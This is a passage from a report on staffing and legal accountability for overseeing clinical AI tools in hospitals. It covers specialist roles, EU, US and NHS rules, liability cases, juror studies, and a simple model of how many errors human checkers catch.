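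This proposal covers both system-level and case-level oversight, as pharmacists do. But the white paper doesn't specify whether the support staff could block an output. If they couldn't, they would advise as pharmacists do, but without the control over supply that backs up a pharmacist's advice. An AI formulary would provide some of that control, because the hospital could refuse to install a tool that wasn't on the list. But it would do little to stop a surgeon from asking a general-purpose chatbot for a chemotherapy dose, one of the dangers that Hashimoto and colleagues describe.

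*Backcasting the Trust Gap* (2026) proposes that the chief AI officer report jointly to the chief medical officer and to the board's quality and safety committee. Reporting to the board could give the officer some independence from the executives who buy the tools. Informaticists often lack that independence.

None of the five proposals includes a trial of the role it describes. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* (2026) notes that there is limited evidence that any framework for governing AI in healthcare works. The proposals are also not fully independent, because Leo Anthony Celi, an intensive care researcher, is an author of both the department proposal and the one for a specialty with ultimate accountability.

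### Is an AI system enough like a drug or a pump?

AI systems can change after a hospital approves them. A drug that a formulary committee admitted in 2020 is still the same molecule today, but a vendor can update a model, and even an unaltered model's performance can drift. Hashimoto and colleagues explain that the FDA lets developers set out changes in advance so they don't need a new review for each one.

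This strengthens the case for specialists, since someone has to retest the tool and an individual user will rarely notice slow drift. It also means a hospital can't simply copy the drug formulary, because a committee's one-time approval covers only one version of a model. Approvals that expire, as Panch and colleagues propose, would fit better. The specialists' experience will go out of date too, so Mahajan and Bates would train them in critical appraisal and continuous learning, with less emphasis on mastering any one product.

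A hospital may also use one AI system in every department, such as a language model that drafts notes in oncology, obstetrics and psychiatry. Departments have traditionally chosen their own technology, and Hashimoto and colleagues warn that buying AI this way leaves nobody with a clear view of the risks across the hospital. A fault in a shared system can spread widely, as when a software upgrade at the Brigham produced more than 850,000 extra reminders in a few days. This strengthens the case for a central specialist who can restrict or withdraw the system everywhere.

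A specialist who checks individual outputs would have to know enough oncology, obstetrics and psychiatry to spot a mistake in any department's notes, which weakens the case for such a role. Pharmacists work across departments too, but much of what they know applies in all of them. For example, a drug that is dangerous for patients with failing kidneys is dangerous for them on every ward. But a specialist who knows how one model fails on thyroid scans can infer very little about how another fails at predicting sepsis.

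Vendors hold much of the information a specialist would want. Pharmacists can read published trials of a drug, and other hospitals use exactly the same drug. But an AI specialist may not know what data the vendor used to train a model or what changed in the latest update. She may have the skill to solve a problem but lack the access she needs, like the engineer who can't open a pump's software.

This weakens the case for specialists, but they can still measure a tool's errors without the vendor's code. Tuttle and colleagues measured the false alarms of Epic's sepsis model at three hospitals around Boston by comparing its scores with patients' outcomes. A specialist could do the same and recommend withdrawing the tool. Repairing the tool is harder. Cosgriff and colleagues argue that hospitals can't simply buy a model and switch it on, because it needs recalibrating for local patients, and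 a hospital may be unable to do that without the vendor. A specialist may do the most good before the purchase, by insisting on a contract that gives the hospital notice of updates and the data to test them.

The last difference is that specialists may be unable to explain an output either. A pharmacist who objects to a prescription can usually say why, for example because two drugs together cause bleeding. The nurses at Duke couldn't tell doctors why Sepsis Watch had flagged a patient. According to *Muscling in and Making Space* (2025), which applies Abbott's theory to the surgical care of older people, an occupation typically bases its claim on knowledge that lets it classify a problem, reason about it and act on it. A specialist who can't reason about an output has little to offer a doctor who disagrees with it.

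This seriously weakens the case for specialists who check individual outputs, but it weakens the case for system-level oversight less, because people can test things that they can't explain. Doctors prescribed lithium for decades on the basis of trials without knowing how it steadied patients' moods. McCoy, Ng and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Understanding and training for the impact of large language models* that when nobody can explain a model, clinicians look at how its developers validated it. A specialist might then be able to tell a doctor that a score has usually been wrong for dialysis patients at this hospital. That would have helped Adam Hart's charge nurse, even without a reason for the errors.

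### Could existing staff do the job?

Hospitals have not settled who should do this work. *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI* (2026), based on interviews with 55 people in four European countries, found that the division of tasks and responsibilities was often unclear and that IT specialists and clinicians had different views. It also found that hospitals are organised so differently that an arrangement that works in one may not work in another. These findings somewhat weaken the case for a single new profession with a standard job, and there are at least three alternatives.

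One option is to teach every clinician about AI, but better training probably won't be enough. Everyone who uses these tools does need some of this knowledge, since health workers already have to interpret and validate AI outputs and explain them to patients, as *AI and algorithmic literacy among health workers* (2026) describes. Training has not kept up, according to *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* (2026). Yet the doctors in the Pakistani trial had completed a 20-hour course and still followed many of the planted errors. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) notes that people with similar knowledge of AI may use it in markedly different ways. Training also doesn't give a doctor access to the patients she never sees, where drift becomes visible.

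McCoy and colleagues want both general AI literacy among clinicians and a smaller group of specialists. They compare AI to MRI scanning. Most doctors need to know very little about scanner physics, but they must know when to order a scan and when the result could mislead them. For harder questions, they can ask a radiologist. Similarly, every clinician would learn about bias, uncertainty and the common ways AI fails, while the specialists would learn to design trials, monitor models and investigate why a tool works badly for some patients. General training would also make the specialists more useful, because a doctor calls for advice only if she suspects something is wrong.

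Another alternative is to extend clinical informatics. Panch and colleagues object that the field focuses on fixed decision rules rather than models that need continual revision. This was a reasonable complaint about informaticists' training, but hospitals could fill the gap by adding statistics and model testing to existing fellowships, which would be much easier than founding a specialty. Informaticists already test alerts silently before launch, sit on the committees that approve them, and have permission to switch them off.

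Some hospitals have taken this approach. Duke AI Health's *Duke Authors Introduce Framework for Clinical Algorithm Oversight* reported that a single committee was overseeing 52 clinical algorithms at Duke. Its chairs were the health system's chief health information officer and the medical school's vice dean for data science. Pairing these roles adds statistical knowledge that an informaticist may lack.

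Extending informatics to cover AI oversight looks like the most practical place to start, but it would carry over the field's weaknesses, including broken alerts that went unnoticed for years and a supply of newly certified doctors that will probably shrink. Giving informaticists responsibility for AI would do little to improve oversight without more staff, a monitoring routine and some protection from the executives who buy the tools.

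The third alternative is to keep responsibility within each clinical specialty, and radiotherapy shows how well this can work. Baeza and colleagues interviewed 32 staff at five English cancer centres that use AI to outline healthy organs on scans so the radiation beam can avoid them. One clinical scientist said that outlining by hand took between half an hour and two hours per patient, while the AI takes five or ten minutes. An oncologist estimated that about three-quarters of the AI's outlines needed no changes and about 2% had to be completely redrawn. Staff correct the drafts, and an oncologist still approves every treatment plan.

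The staff were very positive about the tool, which took over the tedious first draft and left them in control of the result. They could judge an outline by looking at it, so it didn't matter that they couldn't see how the software had drawn it. The centres still teach trainees to draw outlines by hand so that they can recognise a bad one. The researchers relied on what staff told them and did not measure how many errors got through, but it is hard to see what an outside AI specialist would add to checking each scan.

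Whether a specialty can oversee its own AI depends on whether it used to do the task itself, its members still know how, and they can see a mistake in the output. A sepsis score doesn't meet the last condition, because nobody can tell from the number alone whether a 25 should have been a 10. Even the radiotherapy centres would need someone to compare results across patients if the software got slightly worse after an update, though a medical physicist in the department could probably do it.

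Some specialists want AI experts for their own fields. *The ACPGBI AI taskforce report*, written for colorectal surgeons, recommends a chief AI officer for the specialty, who would assess new tools and work with national bodies on regulation. A surgeon in this post would understand bowel surgery far better than a hospital-wide officer could. The report acknowledges the risk of separate silos and says the officer should coordinate with existing digital leads. But if a hospital's note-writing software works well for colorectal surgeons and omits suicidal thoughts from psychiatric notes, neither specialty can decide for the whole hospital whether to keep it.

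## Who answers for it when oversight fails?

Regulators and courts already expect somebody to oversee a hospital's AI. Most regulations place the duty on the hospital or the company that makes the tool, and let the hospital choose who carries it out. Negligence law, however, tends to start with the clinician who made the decision. A nurse or doctor can therefore end up answering for a tool that she didn't choose and can't switch off.

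### Europe's duty to appoint overseers

The European Union's AI Act has the most explicit rules on human oversight. They apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many AI tools that are medical devices or part of one. Article 14 covers the companies that supply these systems. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, a supplier must make it possible for the overseers to:

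- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret an output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse an output in a particular case
- stop the system safely

The list covers oversight of both individual cases and the whole system. A ward nurse might override one sepsis alert, but few hospitals would let her turn off the alerts for everyone, so hospitals would probably have to divide these powers among several people.

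Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". They must also monitor each system and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think it presents a risk, they must suspend it and alert the supplier and the authorities. The article leaves them free to organise their own staff, so a hospital could appoint either frontline users or specialists, but it would struggle to show that a nurse who can only object to an order has the necessary authority.

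Some organisations seem likely to do the minimum. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that teams often assume an organisational chart proves they have human oversight.

The Act requires a second checker only when a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must then separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. Article 14 has no such requirement for medical tools.

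None of these duties binds hospitals yet. In June 2026 the EU gave final approval to an amendment postponing them, EUbusiness reports in *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). According to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of sensitive uses, including the triage of emergency patients, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready, and only one had appeared by October 2026. The legal scholar Raposo complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the EU made mostly cosmetic changes and bought itself time.

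Articles 14 and 26 may never apply directly to most medical AI. Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* explains that a pending revision of the EU's medical device laws would remove AI-enabled devices from the direct scope of the chapter containing both articles. MedTech Europe (2026), which represents device manufacturers, had lobbied to put AI requirements in the device laws instead, to avoid overlapping obligations. The European Parliament was due to vote on the revision in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026). If the revision becomes law, a hospital's duty to appoint competent overseers will depend on what legislators and regulators write into the device rules.

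### American rules and the clinician's review

In the United States, whether the FDA regulates a tool depends partly on whether clinicians can check its recommendations themselves. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) traces this to a 2016 law that excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that, to be excluded, the software must let health professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on them. It must also meet three other conditions, one of which rules out software that analyses medical images.

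In January 2026, the FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on this exclusion. According to ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices*, the FDA now says it won't enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) adds that software for time-critical decisions may fail the independent-review condition, because the clinician may have no time for that review. The FDA did not define "time-critical", and the guidance doesn't specifically address AI.

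A reminder to order a yearly thyroid test would probably not need FDA review if it showed its reasons on the screen, but a sepsis alert that demands action within minutes probably would. The law in effect accepts the clinician's check in place of the regulator's, though the planted-error experiments suggest that the clinician's check is a fairly weak substitute. A hospital could presumably ask a specialist nurse to do the reviewing, since she is also a health professional, but a data scientist without a clinical licence may not qualify.

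Medical devices that use generative AI may get their own rules. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper asking how it should assess and monitor them. Groups representing hospitals and doctors replied that technology companies should be responsible for the devices' safety and performance because those companies are best equipped to evaluate them, Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*.

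Anti-discrimination law places a duty on the hospital itself. Under 45 CFR 92.210, a federal rule issued in 2024, organisations that receive federal health funding must make reasonable efforts to find out which of their patient-care tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and then to reduce the risk that those tools discriminate. Both duties took effect on 1 May 2025. A federal court struck down the wider rule's gender-identity protections that October, but the decision did not target the duty to examine tools.

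A ward doctor usually can't see a tool's inputs, so searching for the listed ones is a job for someone doing system-level oversight, though the rule doesn't say who. That search can also miss a problem, because a tool that uses none of the listed inputs can still be less accurate for one group. The rule's general ban on discrimination would still apply to such a tool.

The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, published guidance on AI in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. It recommends that hospitals set up formal governance, monitor their tools, assess them for bias, train staff and report AI safety events confidentially. The guidance is voluntary, unlike the Joint Commission's rules on equipment maintenance. The two organisations also planned a voluntary certification to accompany it.

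### England's clinical safety officers

England already has a specialist role that covers AI. Two National Health Service (NHS) standards require organisations to manage the clinical risks of health software. DCB0129 applies to the companies that make the software and DCB0160 to the organisations that use it. Each organisation must appoint a clinical safety officer, who must be a suitably experienced clinician with current professional registration and knowledge of risk management.

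Suppose a hospital wants to install a sepsis alert. The manufacturer's officer oversees a log of hazards, such as a false alert that leads to unnecessary fluids, and approves a written case that the product is acceptably safe. The hospital's officer then does the same for local conditions. She might notice that the hospital's fluid protocol makes no exception for dialysis patients, rate how likely and serious the harm would be, and require a change before launch. Both officers are supposed to update their records as problems emerge or the software changes.

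This is system-level oversight, and it comes close to what Adam Hart's hospital lacked. The standards cover health software in general, so they apply to AI without being rewritten, and NHS England told organisations to follow them in its 2025 guidance on AI scribes. They are less suited to drift, which can happen without a software update that would prompt a new assessment. A careful officer could still list drift as a hazard and require regular testing.

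Researchers sent freedom of information requests to NHS organisations and found that many digital tools were in use without the full safety documentation the standards require. The 2018 versions of the standards predate the current generation of AI, and NHS England has been reviewing them.

The officer must be a registered clinician, so she answers to a professional regulator as well as her employer. An American informaticist may also have a medical licence, but no rule requires her to sign a safety case. The officer's registration doesn't give her control over purchasing, and an executive who dislikes her conclusions may also decide whether she keeps her post.

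### Clinicians as "liability sinks"

*Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) argues that the usual way of using AI makes clinicians absorb blame for errors they can't control. The term "liability sink" comes from the heat sink, a component that draws unwanted heat away from the rest of a machine.

One paper gives the example of an AI tool that reads a diabetic patient's records and recommends insulin. The doctor can accept the recommendation or make her own decision. She may not know that the tool is less accurate for people from some ethnic backgrounds, and its answer may make her doubt her own judgement. Yet NHS guidance says that a health professional must make the final decision and may be legally accountable for it. The paper compares her to the driver of a partly automated car. In many Tesla collisions, Autopilot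 handed back control less than a second before the first impact, but in a country like Britain the driver would probably still be liable.

An injured patient in England has good reasons to sue the clinician before the developer:

- In a product liability claim, the patient has to identify and prove a defect in the software, which is difficult and needs expensive experts.
- The main statute, from 1987, doesn't seem to treat software as a product unless it comes with hardware. It also judges a product as it was when supplied, so later updates don't count.
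- In a negligence claim against the doctor, the patient needs less evidence, and the harm is only one step away from the doctor's decision.
- The doctor's employer is automatically liable for her negligence, so the patient can expect to be paid.

The hospital normally pays, but its liability as an employer depends on a finding that the doctor was at fault. The doctor may lose little money and still suffer from the blame. Lawton and colleagues point out that clinicians involved in serious errors can develop depression or post-traumatic stress. Those who get no explanation of the AI's mistake may learn to switch the AI off.

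Patients can also sue a hospital directly, for example over poor staff training. A doctor who loses a case can ask the developer to contribute, but she must prove that the developer was also liable, and the developer's contract may rule out such claims. A new EU product liability directive explicitly covers software and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, but it doesn't change the law in England.

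Clinicians already expect to take the blame. *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'* (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025) describes simulated diabetes and obstetric consultations in which real clinicians used mock AI tools with actors as patients. The clinicians and actors agreed that the clinician would be liable whatever happened. That belief could affect whether clinicians use a tool, though it doesn't establish what a court would decide.

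The 2024 paper mainly proposes redesigning the tools. In the diabetes case, the AI could predict how each treatment would affect the patient's blood sugar and heart risk, without recommending one. The doctor and patient would then decide together. The doctor would still be liable, but for a decision that was more fully her own. This would probably help with patients' preferences, which the AI doesn't know. It would do less about plain errors, since a wrong prediction can mislead a doctor as easily as a wrong recommendation. Lawton, who heads clinical AI at a hospital trust in Bradford, declared as an interest that he could become a "liability sink" himself.

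### The case for a named person

A reasonable reply is that if everyone who designed, approved, bought and used a tool shares the blame, each can point to the others. A company can treat compensation as a business cost, but a licensed person who may lose her career has a strong reason to refuse something dangerous. Holding her responsible also gives the patient someone to ask for an explanation.

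Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, defends a moderate version that would keep the clinician as the legally accountable decision-maker but make those who design and approve the tools do more to justify them. In English law, a doctor isn't negligent if she follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts, provided that the opinion stands up to logic. Berz argues that a doctor is obliged to use or follow a tool that is more accurate on average only if her hospital has endorsed it and she has enough information about the tool and its output to make an informed judgement.

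She adds that courts can draw conclusions against a party that failed to keep or disclose information it controlled. A hospital that never measured its sepsis score's local error rate might then find it harder to blame a nurse for trusting the score. This would give hospitals a financial reason to employ someone to measure that rate.

Lawton and Berz start from different positions, but both object to holding a person responsible for something she can't understand or influence. A pharmacist's personal duty makes sense partly because she can refuse to release the drug, and it works badly when her employer gives her no time to think. A chief AI officer who signs off on tools but can't block their purchase would be another liability sink. Moving accountability from frontline users to specialists is an improvement only if the specialists also get the authority that goes with it.

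### Whom must the manufacturer warn?

The maker of an AI tool may pass some of the responsibility for it to doctors by warning them of its risks. Most American states apply the learned intermediary doctrine to prescription drugs and many medical devices, under which a manufacturer that has properly warned the doctor need not warn the patient. The reasoning is that a patient can get the product only through a doctor, who can weigh a general warning against that patient's condition. Some courts have made exceptions where this reasoning fails, such as mass vaccinations in which nobody makes a medical decision for each patient. New Jersey's highest court made another in 1999 for drugs advertised directly to patients.

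Hashimoto and colleagues expect developers of surgical AI to have a similar duty. A developer that knows its tool is unvalidated for certain patients must say so, and could be liable if the doctor was never told. But a clear warning helps the developer as well as the doctor. If the developer states in the manual that a sepsis score was never tested on dialysis patients, it can argue that whoever used the score on them was at fault.

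The doctor may never see that manual, because the hospital's IT department installed the software. *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017) dealt with a related problem. A patient suffered serious complications after robotic surgery, and the manufacturer argued that it had warned the surgeon. Washington State's supreme court held that the manufacturer also had a duty to warn the hospital, which had bought the robot and decided which surgeons could use it.

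A specialist would be a natural person to receive such warnings for the hospital, but it is unclear whether courts would treat a warning to her as a warning to every doctor on the wards. The doctrine relies on someone who can apply the warning to a particular patient, and a specialist who works away from patients can't do that. She would have to pass the warning on in a form that a busy doctor would notice, or stop the tool from scoring those patients.

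### One injury under three arrangements

Suppose a dialysis patient develops sepsis in hospital. An AI tool correctly flags her at 2 a.m., but she gets no antibiotics until 8 a.m. and loses a foot. Her lawyers can show that treatment at 2 a.m. would probably have saved the foot. The table outlines how negligence law in England or the United States might treat three versions of this case, though the details would vary by jurisdiction.

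| Arrangement | What went wrong | Whose negligence the claim would focus on | Who could face a licensing body |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user checks alone | The ward nurse dismissed the alert without looking at the patient | The ward nurse's | The ward nurse |
| A specialist filters outputs | An off-site nurse read the chart and held the alert back | The off-site nurse's | The off-site nurse |
| A specialist advises on request | A doctor phoned a specialist, who said the score was usually wrong for dialysis patients, and decided to wait | The doctor's, and perhaps the specialist's | The doctor, and the specialist if licensed |

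The hospital could be sued in all three versions, both for its employees' mistakes and for its own. The ward nurse's lawyer would point out that nearly every earlier alert had been false. That may not excuse her, since looking at the patient would have taken a minute, but it would strengthen a direct claim against the hospital because it kept running a tool it knew staff ignored. The developer would be harder to sue, because its tool was right.

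The filter protects the ward nurse, who can't be blamed for ignoring an alert she never received, though she could still be blamed if the patient was obviously ill. The off-site nurse would probably fail if she argued that she had no duty to a patient she had never met, because the hospital employs her to screen patients for danger. In *Warren v. Dinter* (2019), a nurse practitioner in Minnesota phoned a hospital doctor about admitting a patient. He advised against it, and the patient died of sepsis three days later. The state's supreme court held that he could owe her a duty of care even though she was never his patient, because he could foresee that she would rely on his decision.

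That case matters for advisers too. American courts have often found that a doctor who informally advises a colleague owes no legal duty to the colleague's patient. An AI specialist whose job is to give such advice would find it harder to argue that a phone call was informal. The adviser in this example gave accurate information, since the score usually was wrong for dialysis patients. Her mistake was perhaps not adding that the doctor should examine this patient anyway. The doctor could show that he had asked for advice, which would help him but wouldn't settle the matter, because he could have gone to examine the patient himself.

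Accountability also depends on whether the specialist holds a clinical licence. If a data analyst without one had held back the alert, the patient could still sue the hospital, but the analyst would have no licence to lose. The hospital might also have to explain why it gave a clinical decision to someone without clinical training.

In the United States, giving oversight to specialists may shift some liability to the hospital. Many hospital doctors there are independent contractors, so the hospital isn't automatically responsible for their negligence the way it is for an employed nurse's. A hospital that moves decisions from contracted doctors to its own specialists may therefore take on claims it used to avoid. Its lawyers might prefer specialists who only advise, even if a filter would be safer for patients.

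If the tool had never flagged the patient, none of the three would have had an alert to judge. Her claim would then have to rest on the ward's ordinary care, on how the hospital chose and tested the tool, or on how the developer built it.

### How jurors and the public assign blame

Few courts have ruled on injuries involving medical AI, so researchers have asked members of the public to judge invented cases. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave 2,000 American adults one of four versions of a story in which a doctor's treatment decision harmed a patient. The AI recommended either standard or unusual care, and the doctor either accepted or rejected its advice. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor less harshly for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended unusual care, rejecting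 the advice and giving standard care did not protect the doctor in the same way. Hashimoto and colleagues cite survey evidence with similar results.

Doctors may therefore be wrong to assume that standard care is the safer legal choice once an AI has disagreed with them. However, the participants did not hear expert witnesses or a judge's instructions, which could bring a real jury closer to the traditional standard.

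Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, asked 1,334 American adults to act as jurors in the case of a radiologist who had overlooked either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. In the brain bleed case, 56% sided with the patient when the radiologist had used no AI. The share was 50% when an AI had also missed the bleed, a difference that could easily be chance, and 73% when the AI had found it. The lung cancer case showed the same pattern.

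This gives anyone who checks an AI a reason to agree with it. If she follows a wrong output, the AI was wrong too, but if she overrides a correct one, the record shows that she alone was wrong. The incentive is a particular problem for a specialist who filters alerts, because her job is to override most of them. Suppose she reviews 1,000 alerts from a tool like the Boston sepsis model, of which about 40 are true. Even if she recognises nine out of ten of the true ones, she will hold back four correct warnings, all of them logged. A jury would hear about one of those four and perhaps nothing about the 960 false alarms.

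Telling jurors about the AI's false alarms may help clinicians who overrode it. In another version of the brain bleed case, Bernstein and colleagues told participants how often the AI's positive findings were wrong, and the share who sided with the patient fell from 73% to 49%. The effect in the lung cancer case was smaller and could have been due to chance. A hospital that measures its tools' error rates may therefore protect the staff who override them, whether they work on the ward or off-site.

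The public also seems more inclined than doctors to hold the doctor responsible. In *Public vs physician views of liability for artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Khullar and colleagues found that 66% of the public and 57% of physicians would hold the doctor responsible after an AI-related error. Physicians were more likely than the public to blame the vendor. None of these three studies covered a specialist between the AI and the doctor, so they can't show whether jurors would blame the specialist instead of the doctor or blame both.

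## When does adding a specialist reduce errors, and how many would be needed?

Adding a specialist reduces errors if she catches more wrong outputs than users start letting through because they know she is there. That depends mostly on how many of the outputs she sees and whether she notices things that users don't. Simple arithmetic shows how much each factor matters and roughly how many specialists a hospital would need.

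### A simple model

Suppose a hospital's AI tools produce N outputs a day, and a share p of them are wrong. Users catch a share u of the wrong outputs. A specialist sees a share c of all outputs and catches a share s of the wrong ones she sees. If the two checks are independent, so that the errors users miss are no harder than average for the specialist, the number that nobody catches is:

missed errors = N × p × (1 − u) × (1 − c × s)

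The numbers in the table are invented. They are based on 1,000 outputs a day, of which 2% are wrong, users who catch half of the errors, and a specialist who catches 60% of the errors in the outputs she reviews.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Errors missed per day |
|---|---|---|
| Users alone | 20 × 0.5 | 10 |
| A specialist sees every output | 20 × 0.5 × 0.4 | 4 |
| A specialist sees a tenth of outputs | 20 × 0.5 × 0.94 | 9.4 |
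| A specialist sees a tenth, and users relax and catch only 20% | 20 × 0.8 × 0.94 | 15 |
| Users alone, after vetting has halved the error rate | 10 × 0.5 | 5 |

If a specialist sees only a tenth of the outputs, a slight drop in users' vigilance can cancel out her benefit. If users go from catching 50% of errors to less than 47%, the hospital misses more errors than it would without her. Having her see every output is much safer, because even if users stopped checking altogether, the hospital would miss 8 errors a day instead of 10. With these numbers, she has to see at least 83% of outputs before the hospital can be sure that she does more good than harm.

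Vetting here means testing tools before and during use, then fixing or rejecting the bad ones. In this example, it reduces missed errors nearly as much as having a specialist read every output. A hospital that did both would miss only 2 errors a day.

A specialist can do better than the table suggests if she knows where errors are likely. If a tool often fails on dialysis patients, for example, she can read their outputs first. If the tenth of outputs she reads contains half of the day's errors, the hospital misses 7 errors a day instead of 9.4. But a specialist who reads only alerts, like Kaiser Permanente's off-site nurses, can't catch the patients that a tool fails to flag.

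### Why it matters what the specialist knows

The users' and the specialist's checks are unlikely to be independent. Suppose that 10 of the 20 wrong outputs contradict something at the bedside, and the other 10 look wrong only to someone who knows the tool's record. Users catch 90% of the bedside errors and 10% of the others, so they still catch half overall. If the specialist catches 20% of the bedside errors and all of the others, she still catches 60% overall, but together they miss fewer than one error a day.

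Now suppose the specialist and the users find the same errors easy to catch. She catches all of the bedside errors and 20% of the others, which is again 60% overall. Together they now miss about seven a day, so the hospital gets much less for its money from an equally accurate specialist.

This favours a specialist whose knowledge differs from the users' over one who has the same knowledge but more skill. It is also a reason for users to keep checking after a specialist arrives, because she may miss errors that they would catch.

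### How many people would it take?

Reviewing 1,000 outputs a day at two minutes each takes about 33 hours. If a reviewer can read carefully for seven hours a shift and works 220 shifts a year, the hospital needs about five reviewers each day and eight on the payroll. Longer outputs, such as discharge summaries, would take more time. At ten minutes each, the hospital would need about 40 reviewers on the payroll.

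The reviewers will also object to some correct outputs. If they object to 5% of the 980, they will make 49 mistaken objections a day and 12 valid ones, and users would have caught half of those 12 errors anyway. Someone has to look into every objection. Doctors who find that four out of five are mistaken may start ignoring the reviewers, much as nurses learn to ignore sepsis alerts.

Covering nights requires more staff, because keeping one reviewer on duty around the clock takes about five full-time employees, however little there is to read. A reviewer who works 40 hours a week is absent for about three-quarters of the week, so a hospital that can't afford night staff has to let outputs through unreviewed or hold them until morning, when a sepsis alert could come too late to save the patient.

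Reading every output therefore takes about five and a half hours of staff time for each error it prevents. In a large hospital, vetting could take far less time per error prevented. Suppose it takes 1,000 hours a year, including retests after updates, and halves the error rate. It would then prevent about 1,800 errors a year, or about one for every half-hour of work. The 1,000 hours is a guess, and vetting may not halve the error rate, but it could be much less effective and still be the better use of staff. Reading every output makes most sense for tools that produce few outputs and can do serious harm.

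A specialist who reads a random tenth of the outputs prevents few errors directly, but she can notice when a tool gets worse. In four weeks she would read 2,800 outputs and catch about 34 errors. If the tool's error rate doubled, she would catch about 67, a jump far too large to be chance. An individual doctor sees too few outputs to notice this. Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to oversee the system as a whole, as long as nobody tells users that a specialist is "checking" the tool, which would lead them to expect protection in individual cases.

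### What happens when two nurses check a drug?

Hospitals offer some evidence of what a second check achieves in practice. They have long had a second nurse check some drugs before a patient receives them, with fairly disappointing results. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019) reviewed 13 studies, including three of good quality. One of those three found significantly fewer errors with double-checking, one found no association, and the third reported only how often nurses did the checks. None of the 13 measured whether double-checking reduced harm to patients.

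*Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a classic comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medications with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking. If the first nurse was equally careful in both cases, the second caught about 29% of the errors the first missed, which is about half the rate assumed for the specialist in the model. The researchers who made the comparison doubted that the difference mattered clinically.

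Second checkers seem to do better in some tests. ECRI's *Independent double checks* argues that the practice is worth the effort if hospitals use it judiciously. It lists a study in which checkers caught 95% of errors planted in medication carts and pharmacy orders, regardless of their workload. A study of drug errors in anaesthesia reported 58%. But in the simulated trial in Douglass, Elder and Watson's *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (2018), two nurses found more errors than one and still missed many.

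Results are weaker on real wards partly because the second check often doesn't happen. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that nurses did the required check for between about half and nearly all doses. They skipped it when they were busy or interrupted, when no colleague was free, or when the risk seemed low. In the model, a specialist who was supposed to see every output but saw only half would leave 7 errors a day instead of 4.

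Checks that do happen may not be independent. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an observational study of children's wards, describes second checks as "largely performative". The nurse giving the drug talked her colleague through each item, so the colleague mostly just agreed. The checking nurses also had too little time to check more thoroughly.

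Checking independently seems to help. McMullan, Aryal and colleagues (2025), in *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task*, asked 198 people, working in pairs, to find misrouted trains. Pairs were more accurate when they checked independently than when they checked together. Participants also did better when they only had to match information than when they had to analyse it. Comparing a drug label with a prescription is mostly matching, but deciding whether a sepsis score makes sense for a patient takes analysis, so AI overseers may have a harder job than people who check drugs.

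A hospital could use this by having the specialist record her own judgement before she sees the user's. In the heart-sound experiment, though, recording a judgement first didn't protect people from a failing AI, so she would still need good reasons to trust her judgement over the tool's.

These studies probably understate what a specialist could add, because two nurses have similar training and look at the same chart. Pharmacists are a better comparison. When a pharmacist joined the rounds in a Boston intensive care unit, preventable drug harm fell by 66%, which is close to the modeled effect of a specialist who sees every output. The comparison is rough, because the pharmacist could also prevent errors by advising doctors before they wrote an order. Still, the difference between 66% and the 29% for a second nurse is what one would expect if different knowledge matters.

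### Do users relax when someone else is checking?

Social loafing is people's tendency to put less effort into a shared task than they would alone. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) tested for it in two experiments. While doing other tasks, participants monitored an automated system and cross-checked its work, either alone or with a partner. Those who had a partner and expected feedback only on the team's performance made fewer cross-checks than people working alone and found 25% fewer of the system's failures. As a result, these pairs did no better than one person working alone.

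In the model, a 25% drop would mean that users catch 37.5% of errors instead of 50%. A specialist who saw everything would still cut missed errors from 10 a day to 5, but one who saw a tenth would raise them to almost 12. A thinly staffed oversight team could therefore increase missed errors even if users lost much less vigilance than the table assumes.

Participants who expected individual feedback monitored about as well as people working alone, and their teams did better than one person. A hospital could copy this by privately telling each doctor which wrong AI outputs she had accepted. Doctors might object that a lawyer could later ask for those records.

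*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) found less loafing when people had only one task and worked one after the other. Participants searched 320 blurry images, made to resemble mammograms, for the letter E. In one experiment, the second inspector couldn't see what the first had found. People working alone found 40% of the letters and pairs found 71%, slightly more than expected from two people working independently. The pairs also raised more false alarms.

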